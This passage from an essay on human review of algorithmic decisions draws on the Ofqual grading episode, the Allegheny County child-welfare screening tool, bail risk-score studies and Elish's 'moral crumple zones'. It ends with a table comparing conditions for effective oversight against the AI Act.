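The grading of British school students in 2020 shows the difference between oversight by advisers and a challenge from the people affected. With exams cancelled because of the pandemic, the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. When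 the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual demanded confidentiality agreements. The government abandoned the algorithm within days of the A-level results, after students protested. They could challenge it effectively because so many of them received their grades on the same morning, whereas someone refused a loan is usually alone.

Neither reply refutes the later steps of Green's argument. An agency can give reasons and hear appeals while using a badly flawed algorithm, and the existence of appeals may make the algorithm easier to defend. But protecting people's ability to contest decisions is a reason to keep human review alongside the institutional checks Green proposes, which are compatible with it.

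### Screeners who saw past a faulty score

The third premise is also too strong if it means that officials never recognise a wrong score. The best evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016 an algorithm has used public records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Staff must investigate the reports with the highest scores unless a supervisor agrees to an exception.

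A technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reconstructs what the tool should have shown and compares the staff's decisions on correct and incorrect scores. The staff did respond to the tool, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

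Besides the score, the screeners heard what the caller alleged, which the algorithm didn't use, and could look up the family's history in the county's records. A screener who had just read several recent reports about a family would find a low score odd. The faulty scores were calculation errors, so the records already contained evidence that they were wrong. It would have been much harder for screeners to catch a score calculated correctly from a false record.

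The fault was an accident, so the cases it affected weren't chosen at random. The corrected score is also only a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it may still be wrong for the child. The study shows that staff didn't follow the tool blindly, but it doesn't show that they made the right decisions.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of later work in the same county and found a further benefit. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. Staff told the researchers that they considered the whole situation and allowed for what the algorithm left out. A measure of accuracy alone would miss this reduction, though a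 smaller gap does not prove that decisions about individual children were better.

### Judges and risk scores

American judges often have to decide within minutes whether to release someone before trial. Many see a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of one such score in Dane County, Wisconsin. In nearly 1,900 cases, chance determined whether the judge received the score, which was based on the defendant's age and criminal record.

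Overall, providing the score made little difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. It seemed to make decisions more lenient for women, and stricter for men rated as dangerous, but these results are less certain because they come from smaller groups.

The trial tested the effect of giving a judge a score, whereas a legal duty of review adds a person to an automated decision. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, is more relevant to such a duty because it compares the judge with the algorithm alone. The score didn't improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions about cash bail, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse. In this county, then, keeping a human decision-maker protected defendants from some of the algorithm's errors.

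Angelova, Dobbie and Yang reached a less favourable result in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), which examined bail judges' decisions to override an algorithm's recommendations. Courts can observe misconduct only among defendants whom a judge releases, so the researchers used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved if released.

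Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic recent events. The researchers describe the evidence for these differences as suggestive.

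The two studies used different algorithms and measured different things, so they don't strictly conflict. A judge can do better than a crude score across all cases and still be wrong to overrule a good score when the two disagree. Both studies and the results from Allegheny County fit the expected-cost rule, because a reviewer is most likely to be more accurate than the machine when they have relevant information that it doesn't. A judge who learns in court that the defendant has just found a job and a place to live is like the loan officer who telephones the newcomer's employer, while one who only feels uneasy after looking at the same criminal record the machine used is closer to the officer rereading the nurse's file.

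A right to override can therefore do harm on average even though some people use it very well. If ten judges each override an algorithm 100 times a year, and nine of them add ten errors each while the tenth prevents 30, together they add 60 errors. Removing the right from all ten would prevent the 90 errors but lose the best judge's 30 corrections. It would be more useful to find out what the tenth judge does differently, which a court can do only if it measures how overrides turn out.

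### Taking the blame for a machine

The argument that review makes someone answerable depends on the right person being held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish questioned whether this happens in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human in an automated system can similarly take the legal and moral blame for a failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

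One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was shut, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the early blame fell on the operators. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. The operators and pilots did make mistakes, but designers and managers had created the situations in which they made them.

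In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to identify the woman correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was in control. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road, was looking away. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver bore some blame, but the job was to watch a machine that rarely needed help, and people do that badly.

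These are selected cases, so they don't show how often nominal overseers take the blame. But they weaken the argument for having a reviewer mainly so that someone can be held responsible. A loan officer with 30 seconds per file can't reasonably be held responsible for the bank's choice of software, or for the target that allows so little time. The EDPS also warns against using a human overseer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

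Fear of blame can also make the review worse. The EDPS points out that staff may hesitate to override a recommendation in case it later proves correct. An official who wrongly overrules a high-risk score has to explain why, while one who wrongly follows it can point to the score. The rule in Allegheny County added to this imbalance, since a screener needed permission to disregard the highest scores but not to accept them. Such a rule may still be justified where a missed case could lead to a child's death.

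### What a reviewer needs

The evidence points to four conditions for useful review, and the AI Act covers some of them better than others.

| Condition | Why it matters | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Finding what a file leaves out takes longer than reading the score | Overseers must have the necessary support, but there is no minimum time per case |
| Authority | Ofqual's advisers couldn't change how the algorithm was applied | Overseers must be able to reverse the output or stop the system |
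| Independent information | Staff in Allegheny County, and probably the best bail judges, used facts that the score left out | Overseers must understand the output, but need not have other evidence |
| Measured performance | Most bail judges' overrides were no better than chance | Oversight must be effective, but there is no required rate of catching errors |

The authority to override is the easiest to write into law, because an inspector can check whether there is an override button and whether staff may use it. The evidence on bail suggests that giving reviewers authority without information often makes decisions worse. A bank that wants useful overrides could require officers to record which fact the software lacked, such as a new job or an error in a credit record. This would discourage overrides based on vague impressions and give the bank a stated reason to check later.

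Measuring performance is harder, because the bank never sees how the loans it refused would have turned out. Counting only the visible outcomes would make a harsh officer look better than a lenient one. Randomly assigning similar cases to officers helps, because the bank can then compare officers who approve different shares of them. An agency could run a small comparison of this kind before adopting a system, which would provide the kind of evidence Green wants it to publish.
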